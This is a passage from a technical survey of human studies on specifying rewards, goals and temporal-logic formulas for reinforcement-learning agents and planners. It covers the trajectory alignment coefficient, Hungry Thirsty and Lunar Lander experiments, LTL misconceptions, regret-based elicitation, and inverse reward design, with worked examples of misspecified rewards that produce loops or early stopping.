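Comparing a single pair of runs would reveal the fault in the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. In the nine-step layout, drinking for 200 steps returns 100 and fetching food returns about 77, but anyone who knew the task would rank fetching food higher.

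The coefficient is an imperfect guide for an exact planner, however, because the planner's choice depends on which behaviour the reward function ranks first. Suppose a person ranks 12 runs, which make 66 pairs. The reward function matches this order except that it puts the worst run at the top. It is wrong on 11 pairs, so the coefficient is (55 − 11)/66, again about 0.67. A different reward function could get the same score by mixing up only the bad runs, and the planner would still choose a good one. A faulty reward function could even score 1 if the ranked runs don't include one that drinks forever.

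Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking runs of different kinds. In Hungry Thirsty, they took the runs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores. Coefficients from 12 such runs correlated at 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200 runs, and using 25 runs raised the correlation to 0.93.

### Choosing between two rewards

The researchers tested the coefficient by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Each participant did this four times under each of three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with their coefficients as well, and with the coefficients and a chart comparing the rankings. In every condition, participants could also see 12 ranked video clips. The ranking supposedly came from a domain expert, but the researchers had generated it from the number of steps for which the agent was fed.

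| Information available | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a chart | 95% | 1.83 |

The differences from the first condition were statistically significant. Participants also tended to decide faster with the coefficient, but those differences were not significant, and the decision times didn't include the time a real expert would need to rank the clips.

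The choices should have been easy, because in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than two of their 200 steps on average, compared with roughly 30 to 52 for agents trained on the better one. Without help, practitioners still chose wrongly about a third of the time.

The study counted a choice as correct if agents learned better from that reward, but this does not test whether the reward has the right optimal policy. The reward [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0] was the wrong answer in four of the 12 pairs. By the rough calculation above, fetching food nine steps away earns 0.28 per step under this reward and drinking earns 0.2, so an exact planner would fetch the food. The reward therefore seems correctly specified but hard to learn from. Some of the improvement from 65% to 93% may be irrelevant to planners.

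### Tuning eight weights

A second experiment had people write a reward instead of choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants received 15 of these pairs.

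After every change to the weights, all participants saw the returns for both clips in each pair, so they could check which pairs their reward ranked correctly. Six of them also saw the coefficient, which summarises this information, so the experiment measured the benefit of adding the summary.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and counted how often they landed on the pad. The average was 63% for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. Individual results varied widely:

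- With the coefficient: 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17% and 0%
- Without it: 99%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%

The difference was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.08. Participants with the coefficient rated their workload about 30% lower than the others did (2.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), but they adjusted their weights only slightly less often, 44 times on average compared with 50.

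A low coefficient predicted failure more reliably than a high one predicted success. The three final rewards with coefficients below 0.6 never produced a landing on the pad, but success rates for the eight above 0.6 ranged from 0% to 100%. One reward with a coefficient of 0.68 always failed, while another with a coefficient of 0.62 always succeeded.

The submitted weights contain some errors that would also mislead a planner. Two participants, one in each group, gave a positive weight to increases in distance from the pad, which rewards flying away from it. Another gave a reward of 20 for crashing, though a safe landing earned 100. These three rewards are among the five that never produced a landing on the pad.

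The reward with 17% success may instead have failed because it was 1,000 for a safe landing and zero for anything else, which would give a learner no guidance before its first safe landing. A planner would not need that guidance, but it might still land off the pad, because any safe landing earned the reward.

Muslimani and colleagues also used a program to fit the weights to all 148 comparisons by maximising a smooth approximation of the coefficient. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who had used the coefficient to tune rewards by hand.

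### Using the coefficient to screen rewards

Other researchers now use the coefficient without a human designer. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game, and trained agents only on the candidates with the highest coefficients. The comparisons came from a model that judged agents from earlier rounds, so the filter had none to use in the first round. The filter also used the average reward per step instead of the return, which makes clips of different lengths comparable but can hide a loop. A car that earns the same reward at every step has the same average whether it finishes quickly or keeps driving until time runs out, but a planner that maximises the sum would choose to keep driving.

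*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simpler screen, which checks whether a new reward ranks successful runs saved from earlier rounds above failed ones. The result depends even more on which failures have already been saved.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes replacing trial and error with a fixed procedure. The designer lists the fundamental objectives, chooses measurable outcomes that represent them, and fits the weights to people's preferences. Starting from outcomes should discourage designers from scoring intermediate states by intuition.

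In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway driving, and used the coefficient to compare them with known correct rewards. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the correct reward often produced no better alignment than giving it no description. They calculated the coefficient from 500 runs by agents training on the correct reward. These runs may not include the loops or early stops that a faulty reward would make optimal, so a high score would not show that a reward is safe to give to a planner.

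## Experiments comparing goals, rewards and logic formulas

The experiments with experts tested only numerical rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to specify the same behaviour twice, once as a goal and once as a reward. They concluded that people are about equally good at both, though most prefer goals. In their main experiment, however, participants got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals.

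### Copying a robot's behaviour

Rani and colleagues recruited 15 people online for the main experiment, ten of whom had never taken an AI course. The three tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. Six or seven facts described each state, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". Each task allowed four or five actions, including an exit action that ended the task, and every action had a predictable result.

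Participants watched a video of the intended behaviour and then specified it. For a goal, they listed the facts the robot should make true. For a reward, they filled in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, a score of 50 for "holding the suitcase" and "exit" gives the robot 50 points if it exits while holding the suitcase. If several facts are true, their scores add up.

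A specification is correct if the behaviour in the video is optimal under it. It is *underspecified* if some other behaviour is optimal too. It is *overspecified* if the behaviour in the video is the only optimal one, but a smaller specification would also make it the only optimal one. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward is the number of non-zero scores. A reward with only zero scores is correct for every video because it makes all behaviours equally good, but it is also underspecified.

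The researchers ran two smaller follow-up experiments with new participants. In one, the videos also showed when a fact stopped being true. In the other, participants scored facts alone instead of combinations of facts and actions, and did only the suitcase task.

| Experiment | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Videos show facts becoming false | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
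| Scores for facts alone | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only in the middle of the video. A participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. No plan can reach a goal that requires the suitcase to be both held and put down. About 75% of the 37 wrong goals contained incorrect facts, and apparently only one left out a necessary fact. Including a fact from the middle of the video does less harm in a reward table, because the robot can collect a score for picking up the suitcase and still deliver it.

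The scoring also favoured rewards slightly. A goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong, while a reward that allowed a second optimal behaviour counted as right. Four of the 21 correct rewards were underspecified in this way. Without them, 17 rewards and 8 goals would count as correct.

People overspecified more often than they underspecified, the opposite of what Rani and colleagues had expected. Of the 21 correct rewards in the main experiment, 16 were overspecified, as was every correct specification in the follow-ups. An extra fact in a goal is usually harmless if it is true at the end anyway. Extra scores in a reward table are riskier, because the researchers checked each table only against the situation in the video. Almost all of Booth and colleagues' experts added unnecessary rewards too, and many of those rewards failed when food and water were further apart.

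Another 15 people did the reverse task. They saw a correct goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right for 42 of 45 goals and 41 of 45 rewards.

Writing rewards took more effort than writing goals. Participants in the main experiment rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and they spent about 80% longer on rewards. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier, and 11 found them more intuitive. They rated their performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. The other ratings suggest that a higher number meant better performance, so participants seem to have thought they did better with goals, although they got fewer than half as many right as with rewards. How easy a goal feels to write is therefore a poor sign of whether it is correct.

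### What this design could detect

The paper reports no significance test for accuracy. If the 45 specifications of each kind were independent, the advantage of rewards in the main experiment would be significant (p ≈ 0.003). But each person wrote three of each kind. If each person had got all three right or all three wrong, there would in effect be only 15 observations, and p would be about 0.09. The true p-value is probably between these two.

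The equal scores in the follow-ups are weak evidence that the two methods are equally reliable. If all 15 participants in the last experiment had written correct goals, and still only 10 had written correct rewards, five people would have done better with goals and none with rewards. The standard exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.06 for that result, so even perfect goals would not have produced a significant difference. The other follow-up had only five participants. In the prediction task, both scores were too close to 100% to leave much room for a difference.

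The tasks also gave goals little chance to show their main advantage. Rani and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents cannot get stuck in loops. Their general definitions do allow loops, because the robot doesn't have to exit and a table can reward an action that the robot can repeat. Suppose a table gives 10 points for picking up the suitcase and 50 for exiting after delivery, and the robot has to pick it up, drive, put it down and exit. With γ = 0.9, the two returns are

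delivering = 10 + 0.9³ × 50 = 46.5

picking up and putting down for ever = 10/(1 − 0.9²) = 52.6

The researchers do not break down the 24 wrong rewards by the behaviour they produced, so they would have counted a table that caused such a cycle as wrong without recording why. The three tasks may also rule out such cycles, in which case participants had no chance to make this mistake.

The exit action can lead the robot to stop early. Rani and colleagues describe a way to turn any correct goal into a correct reward by giving the same positive score r to each goal fact that is true when the robot exits, and 0 to everything else. But the scores add up, so the robot gets partial credit for an unfinished task. Suppose a goal has two facts, one of them is already true, and the other takes seven moves. With γ = 0.9, exiting at once returns r and finishing the task first returns 2r × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96r,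 so the robot exits at once. A planner that works directly on the goal would have to make both facts true.

### Programming a household robot

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, in which 409 participants programmed a simulated robot that could carry objects between four rooms of a house. About a third had some programming experience, and 8% had some experience with reinforcement learning. Each participant used one of four interfaces to program three of ten tasks, and could run a program and watch the robot before submitting it.

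| Interface | What the user writes | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | steps in order, with loops and conditions | 72% | 6.2 | 67.9 |
| Trigger–action | "if this happens, do that" rules | 68% | 10.2 | 68.9 |
| Goals only | goals with priorities | 60% | 2.8 | 61.6 |
| Full MDP | goals with priorities, plus the relevant states and actions | 51% | 8.7 | 54.5 |

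The researchers ran every submitted program. If the task involved chance, they ran the program five times from random starting positions. If the task had no end, such as avoiding a person who keeps moving, they ran it for 1,200 steps. They counted a program as correct only if every run ended as it should.

Participants who used the full MDP interface did significantly worse than those who used the other three. Participants who wrote only goals also did significantly worse than those who wrote steps, but not significantly worse than those who wrote trigger–action rules. Programs written as goals were much shorter, but participants took about five minutes per task with every interface.

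Each combination of task and interface had only about 30 programs, so the experiment could detect only large differences on single tasks. The study's *Supplementary Material* reports significant differences on four of the ten:

| Task | Significant differences in correctness |
|---|---|
| Move all toys out of the kitchen | sequential and trigger–action above full MDP |
| Take coffee to one room or mail to another, whichever appears | sequential above trigger–action |
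| Move three pieces of mail off the porch | sequential and trigger–action above both goals only and full MDP |
| Take coffee or mail to the kitchen, whichever appears | sequential and trigger–action above goals only |

The other six tasks were moving to the kitchen, avoiding a person, finding a toy in an unknown room and moving it, delivering coffee to a person in an unknown room, staying in the kitchen except when a person was there, and moving coffee to the kitchen. The main paper also reports that goals did better than trigger–action rules on the task of finding and moving the toy, and gives this as evidence that goals suit tasks with many possibilities. But the supplement lists no significant difference for that task, so the evidence for this advantage is weak.

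### Priorities that turn into rewards

The goals in this experiment were rewards limited to three sizes. Participants gave each goal a high, medium or low priority, and the program turned these into rewards of 5, 3 and 1 for any state where the goal was true. It then ran value iteration with γ = 0.92. The tutorial explained that the robot would try to meet its goals "as quickly and as often as possible".

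Rewards of this kind can make a robot stop halfway. In one tutorial exercise, the robot had to bring coffee from the porch to the kitchen and then go back for the mail. The tutorial's solution gave the coffee high priority and the mail medium priority so that the coffee would come first. If a participant ranked the steps of a single delivery the same way, with high priority for "I am on the porch" and medium priority for "the mail is in the kitchen", the robot would go to the porch and stay there. Standing on the porch forever would return 5/(1 − 0.92) = 62.5, while having the mail in the kitchen forever would return at most 3/(1 − 0.92) = 37.5.

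Whether the tutorial's solution works depends on the size of the house. The robot can sense only the room it is in, so both goals include being in the kitchen. If the rewards add up when both goals are true, a robot that has delivered the coffee can earn 5 per step by staying in the kitchen, for a discounted return of 62.5. If it goes back for the mail, it earns nothing for n steps and then 8 per step, for a return of 0.92ⁿ × 100. Fetching the mail is therefore better than staying only if n is five or less. The simulated house was small enough for the solution to work.

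The researchers sorted the mistakes in the incorrect programs by type. The table covers the 50 goals-only participants and 53 full MDP participants whose programs contained mistakes. Some participants made several types of mistake.

| Mistake | Goals only | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|
| overlooking a situation that could arise | 23 | 13 |
| listing each step as a goal | 17 | 20 |
| not setting a clear order of priority | 15 | 12 |
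| misunderstanding what the robot can sense | 10 | 12 |
| using "and" wrongly | 6 | 4 |
| setting an impossible goal | 1 | 1 |
| leaving out necessary states or actions | not applicable | 26 |

A few other participants submitted empty programs, substituted one item for another or made miscellaneous errors.

The lack of priorities between goals mattered most in the task where the robot had to stay in the kitchen but avoid the person. If both goals have the same priority and the person walks in, the robot gets as much reward for staying in the kitchen as for leaving to avoid the person. Staying also saves the trip back, so leaving has no advantage.

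The sensing mistakes resemble early stopping. The goal for clearing the porch of mail has to be "I am on the porch and there is no mail in the room". If a participant wrote only the second half, the robot could satisfy the goal by walking into the kitchen.

Ayalew and colleagues recorded an "infinite loop" only twice, once in a sequential program and once in a trigger–action program. They recorded none with the two MDP interfaces, but this does not mean that those robots always finished. The categories describe what the participant wrote, so a robot that waited on the porch forever would count under "listing each step as a goal". They mention that mistakes with these interfaces often made the robot stand still or behave oddly, but do not count how often each happened.

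### Where the two studies agree and differ

Participants in Ayalew and colleagues' study got 60% of their goals-only programs right, compared with 18% of the goals in Rani and colleagues' main experiment. This is likely due in part to how the task was presented. Rani and colleagues used a video, which shows events in order and may have encouraged people to write down the steps. Ayalew and colleagues gave a written description of the outcome, such as moving the mail off the porch. Their participants could also correct their programs after watching the robot fail. These differences seem to have outweighed the extra difficulty of Ayalew and colleagues' task, in which programs had to work from several starting positions.

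Rani and colleagues compared goals with tables of numbers. None of Ayalew and colleagues' participants chose numbers, and both MDP interfaces in that study used the same goals and priorities. The advantage of the goals-only interface over the full-MDP interface therefore shows that people do better when they don't have to list the states and actions, not that they write goals more accurately than rewards.

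In both studies, many people described a goal as a series of steps. Ayalew and colleagues got their best results from the interface that had people enter steps. The effect of this mistake depends on the planner. If the goal is a list of facts that must all be true at the end, an impossible combination makes the planner report that no plan exists, so the user at least learns that something is wrong. If each step earns a reward whenever it is true, the planner finds an optimal policy and reports success, even if that policy is to stop at the first step.

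An error message helps only if the user can then correct the goal, and neither study tested this directly. In the follow-up with clearer videos, where people could see which facts became false, 73% of the goals were correct. This is encouraging, but five participants are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the videos.

### Writing temporal logic

Temporal logic can express a sequence of steps directly, so it might suit people who think in steps. The experiments on it tested only whether people could write and understand formulas. They had no comparison group that used goals or rewards, so the error rates cannot show which of the three is most reliable.

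Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their project after two of them heard a roboticist explain linear temporal logic (LTL) incorrectly at a research talk and nobody in the audience, some of whom knew LTL, pointed out the mistake. Over two years, they tested students taking an applied logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated English sentences into formulas, explained formulas in English, and judged whether runs satisfied a formula.

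Most of the same group later tested beginners and people who used LTL for finite runs (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). The questions varied between groups, so small differences mean little.

| Group | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when explaining formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
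| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| 31 beginners, after reading a textbook | 66% | 48% |
| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 63% | 39% |
| 22 students, finite runs | 21% | 16% |
| 18 students, finite runs | 25% | 16% |
| 24 respondents from an expert symposium, finite runs | 34% | 20% |

Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than explaining them, and a planner's user has to write them. The experts at the symposium did worse than the two groups of students who answered similar questions. The students had just had lectures on the subject, while the experts had no refresher and initially only 15 minutes.

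The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose someone wants the robot to deliver every parcel it collects, but writes "if the robot collects a parcel, it eventually delivers it" without "always" in front. The formula then applies only to the first step. If the robot isn't collecting a parcel at that step, every run satisfies the formula, and the planner can leave all later parcels undelivered.

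About half of the 57 students also misunderstood "until". They thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened, which holds only for the weak version. A designer with this belief might write "avoid the stairwell until reaching the door" and be happy for the robot to stay where it is, but the planner may send it along a risky route to the door. Other people mistakenly thought that x had to stop being true when y became true.

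Some students tried to write "red stays on until it goes off" as

G red U ¬red

The 2022 paper is wrong to call this formula impossible to satisfy. Any run that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because "until" allows the second condition to be true straight away. If the light starts on, no run satisfies it, because "always red" means the light can never go off. A planner would therefore accept any behaviour in the first case and report failure in the second.

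A formula that is correct in ordinary LTL may also stop working when a designer moves it to a planner with a fixed horizon. In ordinary LTL, "always, at the next step, red" requires the light to be red from the second step onwards. In a finite run, the last step has no next step, so no finite run satisfies the formula.

Two of these mistakes would produce an error message. Leaving out "always" is less likely to alert the user because it usually makes a formula easier to satisfy, which makes the planner more likely to find a plan.

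Some of the same researchers have since used their list of misconceptions to build a program that gives learners exercises and adapts to their mistakes, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). Their 2026 talk *Eventually, Understanding* still introduces the problem with the two readings of "until", one that requires x to become false and one that doesn't.

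### Checking what a formula allows

A user who cannot write formulas might still be able to check one that an expert or a language model has written. The user has to understand the formula and also decide whether any behaviour that satisfies it would be unacceptable, because a planner might choose that behaviour.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether 62 people, including 13 familiar with formal methods, could judge if a specification guarantees that a robot wins capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical conditions and time limits to the operators of LTL. Each participant saw 30 specifications and chose one of three answers for each: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some such plan loses, or no plan satisfies it.

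Participants were right 45% of the time on average. The full set had equal numbers of valid and invalid specifications, so always answering "every plan wins" would have been right about 50% of the time. Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose, the underspecified objectives that a user most needs to catch.

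Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only source of difficulty. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed logical specifications are easy for people to interpret, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

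In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people check specifications better by having them work through examples. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a robot that had to reach a target within 30 steps without getting close to an opponent. One group only gave answers. The other two groups had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. One of these two groups also got feedback from a program that rejected any path that broke the specification.

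| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but drawing paths took about twice as long. The scores look higher than in the earlier experiment partly because there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy.

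Having to draw three winning paths may have encouraged participants to look for good plans instead of bad ones. A specification is unsafe if it allows even one bad plan, however many good ones it also allows. One participant did look for bad plans, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such cases and show them to the user. A planner could help by looking for plans that satisfy the formula but end in a known kind of harm. But if the designer can already describe the harm, forbidding it in the formula is simpler. For harms that nobody has thought of, the software would have to show varied plans and rely on the user to notice what is wrong.

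## Experiments on preferences and on rewards treated as evidence of intent

In the experiments so far, people had to write or approve a complete specification, which the planner then followed literally. A planner can instead treat a goal, an answer or a written reward as partial information about what someone wants, and ask questions when that information is not enough.

### What a goal leaves open

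Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, define a goal as a condition that makes an outcome at least as good as it would be if the condition were not met, other things being equal. They reject the simpler definition that every outcome that meets the goal is better than every outcome that doesn't. For example, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas may slip on a peel while getting them, and could then be worse off than a monkey without bananas.

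Under this definition, the goal "the parcel is at the door" ranks two runs only if they differ only in where the parcel ends up, so it does not rank a delivery that breaks a vase against a failed delivery that leaves the vase intact. Adding the goal "the vase is intact" doesn't settle the ranking, because each run then meets one of the two goals. The designer also has to specify how much each goal matters or put the goals in a fixed order of priority, as lexicographic criteria do with success and cost.

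Some things are goals only in certain circumstances. For example, wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one when it is raining, but worse when it is dry. Wellman and Doyle suggest stating those circumstances or finding a more fundamental goal, such as staying dry.

### Asking about the rewards

If goals need numbers to settle conflicts, a planner can ask for only the numbers that affect its plan. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which Regan and Boutilier first presented in 2009, does this with *regret*, the return that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. The method works as follows:

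1. Put a lower and an upper bound on each unknown reward. Every reward function within the bounds is a candidate.
2. For each policy, find the candidate under which its regret is largest.
3. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
4. If that regret is acceptable, stop. Otherwise ask a question, discard the candidates that conflict with the answer, and return to step 2.

A typical question is whether a certain reward is at least b. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, use a rule of thumb to choose the reward and b. For each reward, they multiply the width of its remaining range of possible values by how often the current plan is expected to collect it. They then ask about the reward with the largest product, setting b at the middle of its range.

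Suppose the door in the four-place corridor is worth 10, the checkpoint is worth somewhere between 0 and 3 per arrival, and γ = 0.9. To keep the example small, suppose also that the planner chooses only between delivering at once and shuttling for ever.

| Possible checkpoint reward | Largest regret from delivering | Largest regret from shuttling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3, before any question | 3.8 | 9 | deliver |
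| 0 to 1.5, after "no" to 1.5 | 0 | 9 | deliver, and stop asking |
| 1.5 to 3, after "yes" to 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | shuttle |
| 2.25 to 3, after "yes" to 2.25 as well | 3.8 | 0 | shuttle, and stop asking |

If the answer to the first question is "no", the planner never needs the exact value, because delivering is optimal for every remaining candidate.

The method can fail when both answers are "yes". A designer who thinks of the checkpoint as progress towards a delivery might value it at 2.5 and answer this way. The planner then computes a largest regret of 0 and shuttles for ever. Its calculation is correct for the candidates, but they all reward every arrival, while the designer had only the first in mind. The questions reduce uncertainty about the size of the reward but can't correct this mistake in its form.

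Regan and Boutilier tested their planner on a simulated system that helps a person with dementia through a 14-step task such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. Twelve reward parameters were unknown, including the cost of delay and of each kind of prompt. The planner needed about 12 questions to reduce the bound on regret to 20% of its initial level, and about 60, or five per parameter, to find the optimal policy.

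Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, so the planner kept a list containing fewer than 5% of the policies that could be optimal. It revised the list in the ten seconds allowed for each answer. With a fixed list, the planner needed almost 35 questions to reach the 20% level and stopped improving soon afterwards.

These counts assume accurate answers, since the answers came from a simulated reward rather than from caregivers. The checkpoint problem was also unlikely to arise in this task. A person never returns to a completed step, so the system could earn the reward for progress only once per step.

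Regan and Boutilier suggest that future systems could ask people to compare whole runs, perhaps using summaries that count the events that earn rewards. Such a summary would make the corridor's loop obvious, because it would show 50 arrivals at the checkpoint and no deliveries.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* starts from a reward function that the designer has already written. It assumes that the designer had a particular environment in mind and chose a reward that works well there. A candidate w for the true reward is then plausible to the extent that the written reward w̃ produces good behaviour by w's standards in that environment:

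P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × expected return under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a distribution over the candidates.

The paper's example is a robot whose designer thought about grass, dirt and a target but not about lava. The designer's map has no lava, so candidate reward functions that differ only in the value they give lava explain the written reward equally well. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, even if that reward gives lava a value of 0.

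The robot's route depends on how it plans. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the return, each step subtracts 1, and crossing the lava subtracts either 0 or 10. A four-step route through the lava returns 6 or −4, and an eight-step route around it returns 2. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that lava is harmful, the route through it has the higher expected return, at 5. The robot goes around only if it plans for the worst plausible reward, as it did in the experiments.

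The same reasoning can remove a loop. A checkpoint bonus of 2 still led to a delivery in the short corridor, but it caused a loop when the door was one square further away. Since the designer had the short corridor in mind, a true checkpoint reward of 0 explains the written reward at least as well as a true checkpoint reward of 2 does.

| Possible true checkpoint reward | Delivering in the longer corridor | Shuttling for ever |
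|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 10.5 |

Shuttling earns 10.5 under the written reward and delivering earns 10.1, so a planner that follows the written reward shuttles. A planner that considers the worst case delivers instead, because in that case delivering earns 8.1 and shuttling earns 0.

This repair works only if the written reward was right in the environment its author had in mind. A bonus of 3, for example, causes a loop even in the short corridor. The method would treat that loop as evidence that the designer values arrivals at the checkpoint, and would favour candidate rewards that make shuttling worthwhile. Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study also wrote rewards that failed in layouts they knew the agent would face.

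The experiments used simulated designers and measured how often the robot touched lava on new maps. Inferring the reward and planning for the worst case reduced contact with lava, even when no sensor identified lava directly. The method worked less well when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the three known types. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of sensor readings that matched behaviour planned on the classified terrain, and estimate how uncertain those weights were. Finding the weights is much easier when the written reward is itself a weighted sum of the readings.

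In the harder tests, the written reward gave 1 for the target and 0.1 for dirt. If reaching the target ended the run, a robot could earn more by driving around on dirt until just before time ran out, and a count of lava contacts would not show this behavior.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which candidate looks worst. One option is to give the starting position the same value under every candidate. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly, which avoids damage but may mean it never finishes the task. Comparing each plan with the behaviour expected in the designer's environment worked best in a preliminary test. With either reference point, the robot may avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, because both are unfamiliar. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes asking the designer follow-up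 questions as the next step.

### One reward for each environment

A reward that works in one environment often fails in another, so designers may have to adjust the same numbers repeatedly. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment. Their program treats each reward as evidence in the way just described and multiplies the probabilities to get one distribution over the true reward.

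The separate rewards can differ numerically. A designer might give grass a reward of −3 on one map and −30 on another. If each number makes the robot take the intended path on its map, both are good evidence of the designer's intent, and the program searches for a reward that makes both paths good.

In the first experiment, 30 people recruited online adjusted sliders to set rewards for terrain on five grid maps. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone wrote both a separate reward for each environment and one joint reward for all of them. The researchers then measured regret in environments the participants had not seen.

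Across the two experiments, writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret. Participants also found it easier. On the grid maps, their average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

The inference step alone might explain this advantage, so Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the joint rewards. Regret fell on the grid maps but was still significantly higher than with separate rewards. Designing rewards separately therefore seems to help in itself.

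Three follow-up experiments, with 80 people each, tested when the method helps:

- **Terrain types per map.** Separate rewards did better when each map contained three or four of the five types. With two types, the trade-offs were easy under either method. With all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as the joint one.
- **Number of maps.** Separate rewards led to less regret overall, but the saving in time was significant only with five maps, not with three, seven or nine.
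- **Range of rewards that work on a map.** A wide range made the map easier but left more uncertainty about the true reward. The reduction in regret was significant on maps with a wide range but not on maps with a narrow one.

Participants saw the path they had to reproduce, so they didn't have to decide what the robot should do or imagine what could go wrong. The results show that once people know the right behaviour, they can find suitable numbers more easily when they work on one environment at a time.

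This was part of the difficulty in Hungry Thirsty, where 11 of Booth and colleagues' experts wrote rewards that worked only when food and water were close together. Nobody has tested whether separate rewards would have helped them. The method would still need at least one environment with food and water far apart, because a designer who never considers that layout provides no evidence about it.

### When the user misunderstands the robot

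Both inference methods assume that a single true reward is correct everywhere. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) show in *Expectation Alignment* that no such reward may exist if the user has false beliefs about the robot. Suppose one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the user believes the reverse. Any reward that the user would accept then makes the robot press the switch that leads to the unsafe state.

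The user's expectations, such as "reach the safe state" and "never enter the unsafe one", apply both to the user's picture of the task and to the real task. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the robot violates an expectation. Their algorithm tries to recover the expectations from the written reward, using an accurate model of the robot and a model of what the user believes.

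It does this with linear programs, which find the best values for a set of variables under linear constraints. The variables x(s, a) are discounted visit counts, the same quantities that appear in the proof about hackable rewards. A set of counts describes a possible policy if, for every state s,

Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The first sum runs over actions, and the second runs over all states and actions. start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 otherwise. The left side is how often the robot is in s, and the right side is how often it starts or arrives there. The return is the sum of x(s, a) × R(s, a), so requiring it to equal the best possible return restricts the program to optimal policies.

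The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. In the user's model, maximise the visits to each state among optimal policies. If the maximum is 0, the user may want the robot to avoid that state.
2. In the same model, look for an optimal policy that never visits the state. If there is none, the user may want the robot to go there.
3. In the robot's model, look for a policy that visits every state on the second list and none on the first. If there is none, find the policy with the smallest total violation.
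4. Ask the user about a state where that policy violates a possible expectation, update the lists, and repeat step 3.

The lists are deliberately too long, because an optimal route passes through many places the user doesn't care about. The robot asks only when it cannot satisfy everything on the lists.

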